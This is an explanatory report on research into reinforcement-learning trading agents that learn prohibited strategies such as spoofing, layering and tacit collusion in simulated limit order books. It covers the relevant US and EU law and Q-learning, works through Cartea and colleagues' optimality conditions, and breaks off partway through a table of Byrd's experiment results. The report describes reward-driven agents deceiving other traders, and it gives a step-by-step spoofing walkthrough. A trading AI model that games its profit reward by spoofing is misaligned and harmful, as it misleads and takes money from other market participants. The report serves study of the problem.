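# What simulated market experiments reveal about reward-driven discovery of prohibited trading strategies

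## Order books, prohibited strategies and learning traders

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides when to buy or sell a financial asset, at what price and in what quantity. Most such programs follow rules that people wrote. Researchers have also built programs that start without a strategy, trade in a simulated market and adjust their behaviour to raise a score based on their profit. Some of these programs came to use strategies that market law forbids, such as placing orders only to mislead other traders. Others kept prices high, much as a cartel would, without communicating. The studies differ a good deal in how much of this behaviour the researchers had already built into the market, the score or the list of permitted moves.

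Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designer did not want. For example, a trading program rewarded for profit may make that profit by deceiving other traders when its designer wanted it to trade honestly.

### The limit order book

Most modern exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, a public list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. The small order book below is from *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), with one order left out for now.

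| Buyers' price | Shares wanted | Sellers' price | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101.01 | 3 | 101.03 | 8 |
| 100.99 | 11 | 101.04 | 20 |
| 100.98 | 18 | 101.10 | 15 |
| | | 101.12 | 4 |

The highest price anyone offers to pay, 101.01, is the best bid. The lowest price anyone will accept, 101.03, is the best ask, and the two-cent gap between them is the spread. Every entry in the table is a limit order, which states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. No one is selling at 101.02, so a new limit order to buy at that price would wait in the book as the new best bid and narrow the spread to one cent. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against orders already in the book. A market order to buy 10 shares would take the 8 at 101.03 and then 2 of the 20 at 101.04. Until a limit order trades, its owner can cancel it, usually at little or no cost. Honest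 traders cancel orders all the time because prices move and their old orders become out of date.

### Spoofing, step by step

Spoofing exploits the fact that an order is visible before it costs anything. On the book above it could run as follows.

1. The manipulator sends a market order for 8 shares and gets them all at 101.03. The best ask is now 101.04.
2. The manipulator enters a limit order to buy 200 shares at 101.00, one tick (the smallest permitted price step, here a cent) behind the best bid. This is the order missing from the table. The book showed 32 shares wanted against 39 for sale; now it shows 232 against 39.
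3. Traders who read the book see heavy demand and expect the price to rise. Suppose they buy the 20 shares at 101.04 and then post bids for 10 more at 101.06.
4. The manipulator cancels the 200-share order and re-enters it at 101.05, again one tick behind the best bid, so that anyone who sells will meet the genuine bids first.
5. The manipulator sells the 8 shares at 101.06 and cancels the 200.

The gain is three cents a share, or 24 cents before fees. Without the false order, immediately reselling the 8 shares would have brought 101.01 each for three and 100.99 each for five, a total loss of 26 cents.

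The trick is risky because the false order might trade. If somebody had sold 50 shares during step 2, the three genuine bids at 101.01 would have absorbed only three, and the manipulator would have bought 47 unwanted shares. Some simulations remove this risk. In the earlier model on which the one above is based, from *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017), ordinary traders deal in single shares and the spoofer reacts infinitely fast, so the false order can never trade.

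The scheme also works in reverse, with false sell orders that push the price down before a purchase. Wang and colleagues reproduce an alleged case from a 2013 notice by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which a trader used both versions within 0.6 seconds, first placing large false sell orders to buy at a lower price, then large false buy orders to sell at a higher one.

No single step in the list is suspicious. Byrd (2022) illustrates this in *Learning Not to Spoof* with two orderings of the same eight actions. A market purchase followed by three low bids, a market sale and three cancellations looks like spoofing. If the trader instead posts a bid and cancels it, sells, posts two more bids, buys at the market and cancels the rest, spoofing no longer explains the sequence, because the false demand does not come between a purchase and a later sale. Checking orders one at a time will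 therefore miss the offence.

### Related strategies

Layering is spoofing with several misleading orders at different prices, which look more like the activity of many traders than one block of 200 shares does. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) lists warning signs for exchanges. One sign, which covers both spoofing and layering, is that a trader enters multiple or large orders on one side of the book, trades on the other side, and then removes the orders.

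Pinging means sending small orders to find out whether larger hidden ones are waiting. Some venues let traders hide their orders entirely, and a small order that fills at once reveals that a hidden order is there. Pinging is the mildest conduct on the list because the trader can learn this without putting false information into the market.

Benchmark manipulation is trading at a loss to move a reference price that determines the payout on one's other holdings. Suppose a trader holds a derivative whose payout follows the closing price of 1,000 shares. Overpaying by ten cents on each of 50 shares just before the close costs $5. If those purchases lift the closing price by two cents, the derivative pays $20 more. Anyone who looked only at the share trades would see a loss. Manipulating the day's last price is also called marking the close.

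In round-trip manipulation, a trader buys and then sells back to zero holdings (or the reverse), profiting from their own effect on the price. This fails if buying and selling move the price equally, because the sales undo the effect of the purchases. It works only if purchases raise the price more than sales lower it, or if other traders buy after the first rise. In the familiar form, pump-and-dump, the manipulator accumulates an asset, drives up its price by buying more or spreading good news about it, and sells to later buyers.

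In tacit collusion, rivals sustain profits above the competitive level without deceit, agreement or communication. Market makers, for example, can do this with the spread they earn between the prices at which they continually offer to buy and sell. Either of two market makers could win customers by quoting a narrower spread, but each has found that the other responds in kind and both then earn less, so both keep their spreads wide. This lasts only while undercutting brings a punishment severe enough to make it unprofitable.

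### Intent and effect in the law

American law defines spoofing by the trader's intent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" on futures and swaps markets. If two traders place and cancel identical orders, but only one planned to cancel from the start, only that trader has broken the law.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the ban on spoofing, explained how it interprets the ban in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). Spoofing requires intent beyond recklessness. Cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is lawful, but even a single order can be an offence if the trader always meant to cancel it, including when part of it was filled. The CFTC does not also have to prove that the trader intended to manipulate the price. Industry groups had asked for that requirement,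 arguing that legitimate trading can look exactly like spoofing from outside, but the commission refused. King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a law firm's guide that also covers the provisions used for shares, lists proof of intent to cancel as a requirement in every case.

The standard of intent is lower for trading near the close, where the same statute forbids "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading. The CFTC considers conduct reckless when it departs so far from ordinary care that the trader can hardly have been unaware of it. A firm that let an untested program trade heavily in the final minutes might find it harder to avoid liability under this provision than under the ban on spoofing.

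European law defines market manipulation largely by its effect. Under *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), generally known as the Market Abuse Regulation, an order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, "false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The person who placed it has a defence if they establish that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The regulation lists algorithmic and high-frequency strategies among the possible means of manipulation. Some offences also depend on knowledge. Spreading a false rumour or feeding a false input into a benchmark counts only if the person knew or ought to have known that it was false. But the benchmark clause also covers "any other behaviour" that manipulates the calculation, without that condition.

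Even in Europe, the detailed guidance refers to intent. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) describe layering and spoofing in terms of "orders with no intention to be executed". They also let authorities assess the warning signs over periods longer or shorter than a trading day, particularly for algorithmic trading. The new rules amend the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) and took effect on 5 August 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026). The 2016 regulation's preamble says that its example practices are not manipulation per se, so a match with a description is evidence, but somebody still has to judge the case.

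All of this assumes that the trader has a purpose. Suppose a firm asks a program to make money, and the program learns by trial and error that posting and cancelling large bids before a sale is profitable. The firm's staff never meant to cancel the bids, and the statute was not written to settle whether the program did. Byrd observes that, on the CFTC's reading, such inadvertent spoofing may not currently be a violation. That gap would presumably shrink once the staff had read the logs, recognised the pattern and left the program running. By contrast, the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, holds in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that firms remain fully accountable for what their self-learning systems do, and gives spoofing learned without any bad intent as an example. That position fits a law about misleading signals much better than one about intent to cancel.

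Tacit collusion, by contrast, is generally lawful. Linklaters' *Agentic AI*, a law firm's briefing, says that parallel conduct without an agreement or concerted practice "is not itself unlawful". Norton Rose Fulbright's *OECD workshop addresses algorithms and collusion issues* explains that authorities traditionally need some proof of direct or indirect contact between firms to find an illegal agreement. However, Business at OECD, an industry body, accepts that tacit collusion may sometimes amount to abuse of a collective dominant position under European law. Brambilla (2026), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, sees a growing enforcement gap where pricing algorithms discover collusion by themselves, and asks whether the existing concept of a "concerted practice" could be extended to such cases.

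The word "prohibited" therefore fits deliberate spoofing and benchmark manipulation well, but it fits pinging only in some circumstances and unintended spoofing only under some laws. It mostly describes what competition authorities would like to prevent when it is applied to tacit collusion.

### How a program learns to trade

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from a numerical reward. At each step, the learning program, called the agent, observes a state. A trading agent's state might include whether it holds shares, whether it has orders waiting and how the price has moved. The agent then chooses an action, such as buying, posting a bid, cancelling an order or doing nothing. It receives a reward, typically the change in its cash or wealth, and the market moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that links states to actions, and training searches for the policy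 with the largest total reward.

Later rewards count for less because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a dollar ten steps away is worth about 35 cents now. The spoofer in the example spends several steps buying, posting and waiting before the money arrives, so spoofing is never worthwhile for an agent that discounts steeply enough.

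Q-learning, the method in several of the experiments, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, and the maximum is the value of the best action available in that state. The bracketed term measures the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that error to correct.

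Suppose the agent has already learned that selling is worth 24 cents when it holds shares and the price has risen. In an earlier state, when it holds shares but the price has not yet risen, it happens to post a large bid. It pays a one-cent fee, and the price rises. If γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and the old estimate is zero, the bracket equals −1 + 0.9 × 24 = 20.6 cents, so the value of posting the bid rises from 0 to 2.06 cents. With repetition, it approaches 20.6 cents. The update credits the false order with part of the value of the later sale, and it contains no term for whether the order misled anyone.

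The agent has to stumble on the bid before it can value it, so training includes some deliberate randomness. A common scheme picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best-rated action otherwise. Another, Boltzmann exploration, picks each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value:

$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,j)}}$$

The original form of Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, which requires a finite list of states and actions. Order prices and sizes have too many possible values for this to be practical. Byrd (2025), in *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams*, describes the usual solution, which is to replace the table with neural networks. A deep Q-network accepts continuous measurements of the market but still chooses from a fixed list of actions. Deep deterministic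 policy gradient (DDPG) removes this restriction by training two networks together. An "actor" turns the state into real-valued actions, such as a price and a quantity, and a "critic" estimates their Q-value. During training, the agent explores by adding random noise to the actor's output. A refinement called TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate Q-values.

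### Simulated markets and their background traders

Letting an agent experiment on a real exchange would be expensive and possibly criminal. Replaying old market data is safe but useless for studying spoofing, because recorded traders cannot react to an order that was never there. Public records also don't show who placed each order, so researchers cannot reconstruct one trader's sequence of actions. An agent-based simulation avoids these problems by running an artificial exchange with a working order book and many trading programs, each with its own information and strategy. Prices emerge from their orders. The learning agent trades among these background traders, most of which follow fixed rules.

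Zero-intelligence traders are the simplest. Each has a private valuation of the asset and offers to trade at a random distance from it. In Wang and Wellman's version, a buyer who values a share at *v* bids a price drawn uniformly from between *v* − R<sub>max</sub> and *v* − R<sub>min</sub>, where the two constants are the largest and smallest surplus the buyer seeks. The trader may accept a good existing quote, but it infers nothing from the rest of the book, so a false order behind the best bid does not affect its decisions.

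Value traders compare the market price with an estimate of the asset's underlying worth, buying when the price is low and selling when it is high. The simulation generates that worth separately from trading. Wang and Wellman let it wander randomly while pulling it back towards a long-run average r̄:

$$r_t = \max\{0,\; \kappa\bar r + (1-\kappa)\,r_{t-1} + u_t\}$$

The constant κ sets the strength of the pull, and *u* is a random shock. Traders observe this value only with noise. Value traders do not look for signs of demand in the order book either, and they tend to push a manipulated price back toward the underlying value.

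Order-book traders are the ones a spoofer can fool. A simple type adds up the shares wanted and the shares for sale, giving more weight to some price levels than to others, and bets that the price will move away from the heavier side. In the worked example the unweighted share of buy orders jumps from 45 to 86 per cent when the 200-share order appears. Wang and Wellman use a subtler type, the heuristic belief learner, which estimates from recent orders the chance that a bid at price P will find a seller:

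$$f(P) = \frac{TBL(P) + AL(P)}{TBL(P) + AL(P) + RBG(P)}$$

TBL counts bids at or below P that traded, AL counts offers to sell at or below P, and RBG counts bids at or above P that failed. The trader then picks the price that maximises its gain from a trade multiplied by the chance of trading. A large buy order that sits unfilled adds to the failed bids, and adds more the longer it sits. Low bids then seem very unlikely to trade, so the deceived trader bids higher and pays more.

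Researchers who choose the traders in a simulation largely decide whether spoofing can be profitable, since a market made up only of zero-intelligence traders has nobody to deceive. Wang and colleagues tested whether traders would choose strategies that expose them to spoofing. They simulated hundreds of combinations of strategies and looked for equilibria, meaning mixtures in which no trader would gain by switching to another available strategy. Without a spoofer, traders preferred to read the order book across a range of markets, and this made prices more accurate. With a spoofer present, fewer traders relied on the book, but some still did, because the information was worth using even when part of it was false, at least compared with the other strategies available.

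## Exact models of when spoofing maximises profit

A trading program may learn to spoof because of the reward and the market, or because of some accident of training. Researchers can tell these causes apart by calculating the best strategy exactly, without any training. They write down every situation the trader can face, every action open to it and the chance of each result, then solve for the best strategy with standard methods. If that strategy includes spoofing, then spoofing increases the reward in that market. The two main studies of this kind differ most in how much of the strategy the researchers wrote into the model by hand.

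### Spoofing as a move on a grid

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who manages a portfolio of two futures contracts, A and B, while prices are rising. The paper represents portfolio growth as a small grid, with each square a level of growth. Buying A moves the trader up one square, buying B moves them right, and selling moves them back. The goal is the top right corner.

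| Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | Blocked | Target |
| Bottom left | Bottom centre | Bottom right |

The blocked square represents poor liquidity. A trader in the top left who tries to buy B finds no seller at an acceptable price. The honest route, through the bottom row, takes four trades. The alternative is a single action called "manipulative buy", which combines a large false sell order, its cancellation and a purchase of B at a better price. In the model, this action moves the blockage from the top row to the bottom row and leaves the trader in the top centre, one trade from the target.

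Honest and manipulative trades each give a reward of −1, doing nothing gives 0, and the target gives 1. Value iteration solves the model by recalculating the value of each square from the squares reachable from it until the values settle. The discount factor is 0.95. The paper's results fit a target that keeps giving 1 at every later step, which makes it worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A single reward of 1 would not offset the trades needed to reach the target from most squares. From the top left, spoofing is then worth −1 + 0.95 × (−1 + 0.95 × 20) = 16.1, while the honest route is worth 12.6.

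Across the two possible positions of the blockage, the trader has a decision to make in eight squares. A manipulative action was among the best choices in seven of them, but in six of those seven an honest action did equally well because it cost the same and could lead along an equally short route. Spoofing was strictly better only in the top left square with the way blocked, so the finding depends on that one square.

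Martínez-Miranda and colleagues gave the trader spoofing as a predefined action and assumed that it always works. They acknowledge choosing a grid on which manipulation could be optimal, and they warn that it might not be on a more complex one. They also ran the strategies on historical closing prices of the S&P 500 and NASDAQ Composite over 92-day periods. Spoofing made 7.68 per cent on average, honest trading 6.85 and holding the contracts 5.83. The simulated orders could not move these recorded prices, so the extra profit reflects the growth that the researchers credited to manipulative actions. In a companion model of pinging, the trader cannot see whether hidden orders exist and has to act on a belief about them. Pinging was optimal in that model after every observation.

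In the model, a trader who maximises growth will use a false order where honest trading is blocked, if the false order reliably improves the price and costs no more than an honest one. The model cannot show whether false orders have this effect in real markets, or whether a trader without a ready-made "manipulative buy" action would combine the necessary steps itself.

### A market maker with ordinary orders

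In November 2023, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, took the button away. They contrast their approach with a 2020 model by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, which includes spoofing as an explicit action. In the new model a market maker acts at fixed intervals and chooses from ordinary orders:

- a limit order to buy or sell one unit at the best price
- a large limit order to buy or sell at the best price
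- a market order to buy or sell one unit
- nothing

Every limit order, large or small, expires before the next step. At most one unit of a large order can trade.

The market maker sees its own inventory *q*, which is negative if it has sold more than it owns, and the tilt of the order book. The measure of tilt is volume imbalance:

$$\omega = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a}$$

V<sup>b</sup> is the number of shares wanted at the best bid and V<sup>a</sup> the number for sale at the best ask. The book is buy-heavy if ω is above 1/3, which means the best bid has more than twice as many shares as the best ask. It is sell-heavy if ω is below −1/3, and neutral in between. The small order book in the previous section, with 3 shares at the best bid and 8 at the best ask, has ω = −5/11 and is sell-heavy. Fourteen more shares at the best bid would make it buy-heavy. The false order in that example sat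 one tick behind the best bid, where this formula would not count it. Here the large order goes in at the best price and might trade.

The reward at each step is the change in wealth less a penalty for inventory:

$$u = Y - \lambda\,(q')^2$$

*Y* is the change in wealth, *q′* is the inventory after the action, and λ is the market maker's inventory aversion. A limit order that fills earns half the spread and a market order loses half the spread, because both trade at a best quote and the model's value for the asset is the midpoint between the quotes. The midpoint moves at random whatever the market maker does, so nobody in this model profits by pushing the price. The only way a false order can help the market maker is by letting it trade sooner at a favourable quote.

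A market maker with positive inventory has an incentive to sell, because the inventory penalty is lower closer to zero. The 2023 paper defines spoofing in this case as a large buy order at one step followed by a sell limit order at the next, and neither order counts as spoofing on its own. With negative inventory, the buy and sell sides are reversed.

This list of actions includes one that is useful only for manipulation, the large order. It has the same chance of a fill as a small order, earns the same immediate reward and can trade no more than one unit. It differs only in tilting the order book. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, an Oxford thesis with the latest version of the model, likewise notes that a market maker with no wish to manipulate would have no use for the large order. So although the authors removed the ready-made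 sequence, the algorithm has much less to discover than one that had to find a price, a size and a moment to cancel.

### Why a tilted book should help

Cartea and colleagues estimated the chance of a fill from Nasdaq data for April 2023, leaving out the first and last 15 minutes of each day. They imagined placing a one-unit order at the back of the queue at the best price and checked whether later trading would have reached it. The chances for Apple shares over one second were as follows.

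| State of the book | Buy order fills | Sell order fills |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 22.0% | 10.5% |
| Neutral | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| Buy-heavy | 11.8% | 19.1% |

A surplus of bids encourages others to buy. In a buy-heavy order book for Apple stock, market orders to buy arrived about nine times as often as market orders to sell. The buy orders were smaller on average but still accounted for about four times as many shares. This buying benefits anyone with a sell order waiting.

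The evidence is weaker for the model's next step, which requires the book to stay tilted after the large order has gone, when the market maker posts its sell order. Cartea and colleagues assume that it always does, because other traders react with a delay and add their own orders on the heavy side. Their tables show more new bids than new offers in a buy-heavy book, measured in shares, but also more cancellations of bids. For every 464 shares of new bids in a buy-heavy Apple book, there were 419 shares of new offers, while traders cancelled 427 shares of bids and only 304 of offers. After cancellations, offers grew faster than bids, as they did for the other five stocks in the study. An Apple book that was buy-heavy at one moment was still buy-heavy a second later only 43 per cent of the time.

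Another problem is that the fill chances come from order books that became imbalanced without spoofing. A book is often buy-heavy because few shares are for sale, so a new sell order starts near the front of a short queue. A false bid changes the ratio without shortening that queue. A spoofer may therefore not get the full rise from 10.5 to 19.1 per cent, though it is hard to say how much would be lost without an experiment in which false orders create the imbalance.

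### The conditions for spoofing

The theory starts from the pattern in the table: a sell order fills most easily in a buy-heavy book and least easily in a sell-heavy one, and the reverse holds for a buy order. Write p<sup>b</sup> for the chance that a buy order fills and p<sup>a</sup> for a sell order, with the subscripts BH, N and SH for buy-heavy, neutral and sell-heavy. Cartea and colleagues add two conditions:

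$$p^b_{BH} < p^a_{BH} \quad (C1) \qquad\qquad p^a_{SH} < p^b_{SH} \quad (C2)$$

C1 requires that sell orders fill more easily than buy orders when the book is buy-heavy. It ensures that a market maker who has made the book buy-heavy and wants to sell will then do so. C2 requires that buy orders fill more easily than sell orders when the book is sell-heavy, which makes it worthwhile to open the sequence with a large buy. For a market maker who is short and wants to buy, the two conditions swap roles.

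The 2023 paper concludes that if both conditions hold, the best strategy spoofs over a range of inventory aversion. It does so when the market maker is long in a sell-heavy book, when it is short in a buy-heavy book, and on one side or the other in a neutral book. The range has an upper limit and disappears as the spread shrinks to zero. The conditions do not depend on the discount factor, which only has to be above zero. The spoofer in the previous section had to pay before it could profit, but this market maker gives up nothing by posting a large order instead of a small one on the same side, so any weight on the future can decide between them.

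A third condition helps to identify which side spoofs in a neutral book:

$$p^a_{BH} - p^b_{SH} < (p^b_{SH} - p^b_N)\,\min\left\{\frac{p_{N|BH}}{p_{BH|BH}},\ \frac{p_{N|N}}{p_{BH|N}}\right\}$$

$$p^b_{SH} - p^a_{BH} < (p^a_{BH} - p^a_N)\,\min\left\{\frac{p_{N|SH}}{p_{SH|SH}},\ \frac{p_{N|N}}{p_{SH|N}}\right\} \quad (C3)$$

A term such as p<sub>N|BH</sub> is the chance that a buy-heavy book becomes neutral by the next step if nobody posts a large order. Both lines limit the gap between the two best fill chances, which are for selling into a buy-heavy book and buying in a sell-heavy one. If one chance were much higher than the other, a market maker in the state with the higher chance would rather stay there than flip the book.

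When C3 holds, a long market maker will spoof from a neutral book if

$$p^b_N - p^a_N > \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,(p^b_{SH} - p^a_{BH})$$

where γ is the discount factor. Otherwise a short one will. The left side compares the immediate chances of a fill, and the right side compares what each kind of tilt is worth later. For Apple at one second and γ = 0.95, the left side is 0.021 and the right side 0.014, so it is the long market maker that spoofs.

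### One state worked through

This example uses the Apple estimates at one-second intervals, with γ = 0.95. The market maker is long and the book is sell-heavy. If inventory aversion is positive but too small to affect the sums, and the cap on inventory is ignored, only the state of the book matters. With value measured in half-spreads, each fill of a limit order earns 1.

In this case the best strategy alternates. It posts a large buy when the book is sell-heavy and a large sell when the book is buy-heavy, and each order sets up the next. The two values satisfy

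$$V_{SH} = 0.2196 + 0.95\,V_{BH} \qquad\qquad V_{BH} = 0.1910 + 0.95\,V_{SH}$$

which gives V<sub>SH</sub> = 4.113 and V<sub>BH</sub> = 4.099. A neutral book is worth less, 4.044, because neither kind of order fills easily there. Left alone, a sell-heavy Apple book stays sell-heavy with probability 0.42, becomes neutral with probability 0.37 and becomes buy-heavy with probability 0.21. The choices in the sell-heavy state therefore compare as follows.

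| Action | Expected reward now | Discounted future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large buy | 0.2196 | 3.8937 | 4.1133 |
| Small buy | 0.2196 | 3.8802 | 4.0998 |
| Large sell | 0.1048 | 3.9077 | 4.0125 |
| Small sell | 0.1048 | 3.8802 | 3.9850 |
| Nothing | 0 | 3.8802 | 3.8802 |
| Market sell | −1 | 3.8802 | 2.8802 |

The market maker slightly prefers to sell, but its best action is to place a large buy order. An immediate sell order would succeed 10.5 per cent of the time. The large buy order makes the book buy-heavy, and the next sell order then succeeds 19.1 per cent of the time. A small buy order is worse because it leaves a 37 per cent chance of a neutral book.

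The margin over the small buy is only about a third of one per cent, but that is the profit lost by departing from the best strategy once. A market maker that could never place large orders would have a value of 3.69 in this state, so the manipulative strategy as a whole is worth about 12 per cent more than the best honest one.

### Two motives for the same order

What happens if the false order trades? The market maker earns half the spread but ends up with one more unit than before. It prefers to avoid the fill only if

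$$h < \lambda(2q+1) + \gamma\,(V_{BH,q} - V_{BH,q+1})$$

where *h* is half the spread. The first term on the right is the immediate increase in the inventory penalty, and the second is the loss of future value from holding an extra unit.

When this inequality holds, the large order is there to help bring inventory back towards zero, and having it filled is undesirable. This is what most people mean by spoofing. When the inequality fails, the market maker benefits from the fill, because it has bought at the bid and can quickly sell at the ask into a book that its own order has tilted, earning the spread. The example above is the second kind, since the penalty was too small to matter.

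Cartea and colleagues solved the model for a market maker holding two units in a sell-heavy book, with five-second intervals. For Amazon, the manipulative sequence was optimal only where the market maker wanted the fill. For Cisco, it was optimal both at low inventory aversion, where the market maker wanted the fill, and at somewhat higher aversion, where the market maker wanted to avoid the fill.

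The 2023 paper calls all of this spoofing. In a talk the following February, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, kept that word for cases in which the market maker prefers no fill, and called the rest manipulation for a round-trip trade. The thesis does the same. The distinction matters under the American ban, which depends on intent to cancel. A market maker that hopes its large bid will trade does not fit it well, even though the bid misleads other traders just as much. García Arenas regards this as a gap in the statute, and adds that orders which simply expire may escape it as well. (The narrower definition has its own difficulty, since somebody would have to establish which outcome a program preferred. In this model that is a matter of comparing two numbers.)

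### The test on Nasdaq data

Cartea and colleagues checked the conditions for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second. C1 and C2 held in all 18 cases, and C3 held in all but Microsoft at half a second. The basic ordering of fill probabilities was reversed by a negligible amount in one case, which the paper does not discuss. For Tesla at one second, a buy order filled with probability 0.2660 in a neutral book and 0.2661 in a buy-heavy one.

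This tests whether the market offers an incentive to spoof. It did not involve running an algorithm on Nasdaq or posting false orders to observe the effect. The link between an imbalanced order book and the chance of a fill was consistent across very different stocks, so it does not seem peculiar to one type. The average queue at the best bid, for example, was about 114 shares for Microsoft and more than 3,300 for Intel.

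The 2023 paper also relaxes the assumption that a large order always works. In this version, the order fails with probability κ, and the book is then equally likely to end up in either of the other two states. The main result still holds if the large order makes the intended tilt more likely and both of the other states less likely. For most of the stocks, this puts the upper limit on κ between 0.2 and 0.5. For Cisco and Intel, whose books change slowly, the limit is between 0.04 and 0.2, so a false order might have to succeed up to 96 per cent of the time.

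For Apple at one second, the requirement is a success rate above 60 per cent, whereas only 43 per cent of genuinely buy-heavy books stay buy-heavy for a second. The theorem therefore covers only a false tilt that outlasts a real one. If false tilts faded as fast as real ones, the large buy would do worse than the small buy in the worked example, but a large sell would still be optimal in a buy-heavy book, so manipulation would become less common without disappearing.

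In his thesis, García Arenas corrects the 2023 version of the theory, which assumed that each type of order is best over some range of inventory aversion. Such a range can be empty, in which case the large order is never the best choice. C1 and C2 are then not enough, so his revised theorem also requires the fill chances in the two heavy states to be similar. (In the thesis's numbering, C3 concerns κ and C4 is the similarity condition, a slightly stricter form of the old C3.) Microsoft at half a second fails the new test, so the guarantee now covers 17 cases instead of 18. García Arenas runs this check with κ = 0, which still assumes that the false order always works.

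Spoofing can still be optimal in a market that fails the test, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, solving the model directly with Microsoft's half-second estimates, negligible inventory aversion and γ = 0.95 shows that the alternating strategy is still optimal.

García Arenas also tested whether manipulation remained optimal when the model changed. It did with a trading session of only 30 steps, mostly at inventories close to zero. With data for Amazon and Cisco, it also remained optimal when the asset's value trended slightly upward, when each order could be placed at any of three price levels, and when two units of the large order could fill. He also found manipulation with two market makers in the same book. All of these variants keep the central assumption that other traders respond to a false tilt as they would to a real one.

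### From the best strategy to a learning program

The step from "spoofing is optimal" to "an algorithm will learn to spoof" depends on an explicit assumption in Cartea and colleagues that the algorithm finds the optimal strategy. Under that assumption, a program that learns by trial and error and one that plans from estimated probabilities will both manipulate the book, provided that the market meets the conditions and the firm's inventory aversion falls in the right range. Neither program needs instructions to deceive or a representation of other traders' beliefs. Better training does not prevent manipulation in such a market, because it brings the program closer to the manipulative strategy.

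The program needs to observe the order book's volume imbalance, or something closely related to it. This is realistic, since an AFM survey cited by Cartea and colleagues found that volume imbalance was among the key inputs of trading algorithms at Dutch firms.

The classical proof that Q-learning converges assumes a finite table of states and actions, a market whose probabilities stay fixed, endless repetition of every action in every state, and a learning rate that gradually shrinks. The model's 3 states of the book, limited inventory and 7 actions suit such a table. A program that uses neural networks to handle hundreds of inputs has no such guarantee of convergence.

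Even in the small model, learning could be slow. In the worked example, the large buy earns 0.0135 half-spreads more than the small buy, but the reward from a single step varies randomly by about 30 times that amount. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, as in the previous section's illustration, the estimates would keep fluctuating by more than that difference. A program that stopped training early might well settle on small orders and never manipulate the market.

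Other traders may also change their behaviour. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, fewer traders relied on the order book once a spoofer was present, which would presumably weaken the link between tilt and fills. García Arenas replies that one can recalculate the conditions with the new probabilities, whether or not the market has settled. That works for a regulator checking a market at one moment, but the convergence proof still doesn't cover a program that learns while the probabilities are changing.

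The theory does not cover programs that stop short of the optimum, so their behaviour has to be studied by training them. Such programs may miss a profitable manipulation, or errors in their estimates may lead them to manipulate in markets where it is unprofitable. Cartea and colleagues set the second possibility aside on the grounds that such mistakes depend on the particular algorithm.

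## Experiments with a single learning trader

Several researchers have trained one learner at a time, either among simulated traders or against a formula for how prices respond to orders. Most of these learners ended up manipulating the market, though often in large part because of choices the researchers had made.

### A Q-learner that could post and cancel bids

In 2022 Byrd put a Q-learner into an open-source market simulation with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders and 10 order-book traders. Only the order-book traders react to false demand. Their messages took 21 to 399 microseconds to reach the exchange, while the learner's took 33 nanoseconds. Such a large speed advantage makes spoofing safer than it would be among equally fast rivals.

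Byrd first ran a hand-written spoofer through 960 simulated market days and an honest version of it through another 200. Spoofing was profitable, at the expense of the order-book traders. The spoofer took more from them when it placed larger false bids, up to a limit, but the distance of those bids from the best price made no difference within the range tested. These runs left open whether a trader that learns from its profits would discover spoofing.

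The learner knew seven things about its situation, each either true or false:

- it holds shares
- it bought those shares at a favourable price
- buying now would cost less than a reasonable price
- selling now would reach its profit target
- selling now would exceed its maximum loss
- it has unfilled orders
- the market has moved since it placed them

The learning agent had six actions: buy a set quantity immediately, bid for a set quantity slightly below the market, sell everything it held, cancel its unfilled orders, cancel and re-post its bid, or do nothing. An honest trader might use any of these, but the fixed honest strategy Byrd wrote for the same agent used only four and never posted a bid below the market. The fixed spoofing strategy used all six. "Cancel and re-post" is especially useful to a spoofer, who has to keep a false bid close to a rising price without letting it trade.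 Byrd also set the size of the bid and its distance from the best price, so the agent did not have to learn either.

The learner's reward was its profit or loss in dollars each time it sold its shares, minus a small charge for every request it sent to the exchange. Seven true-or-false facts allow at most 128 situations, so with six actions the learner had at most 768 values to estimate. Byrd trained it for 10 simulated days with Boltzmann exploration, tested it on 10 more, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

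The table gives average daily profits in dollars. The first two rows show the fixed strategies, and the others show the learner with bids of different sizes.

| Strategy | Spoofer or learner | Fastest order-book trader | Each other order-book trader | Each value trader | Each zero-intelligence trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, honest | 517 | 1,985 | −1,654 | −30 | 55 |
| Fixed, spoofing | 48,627 | −14,827 | −158,853 | 531 | 2,261 |
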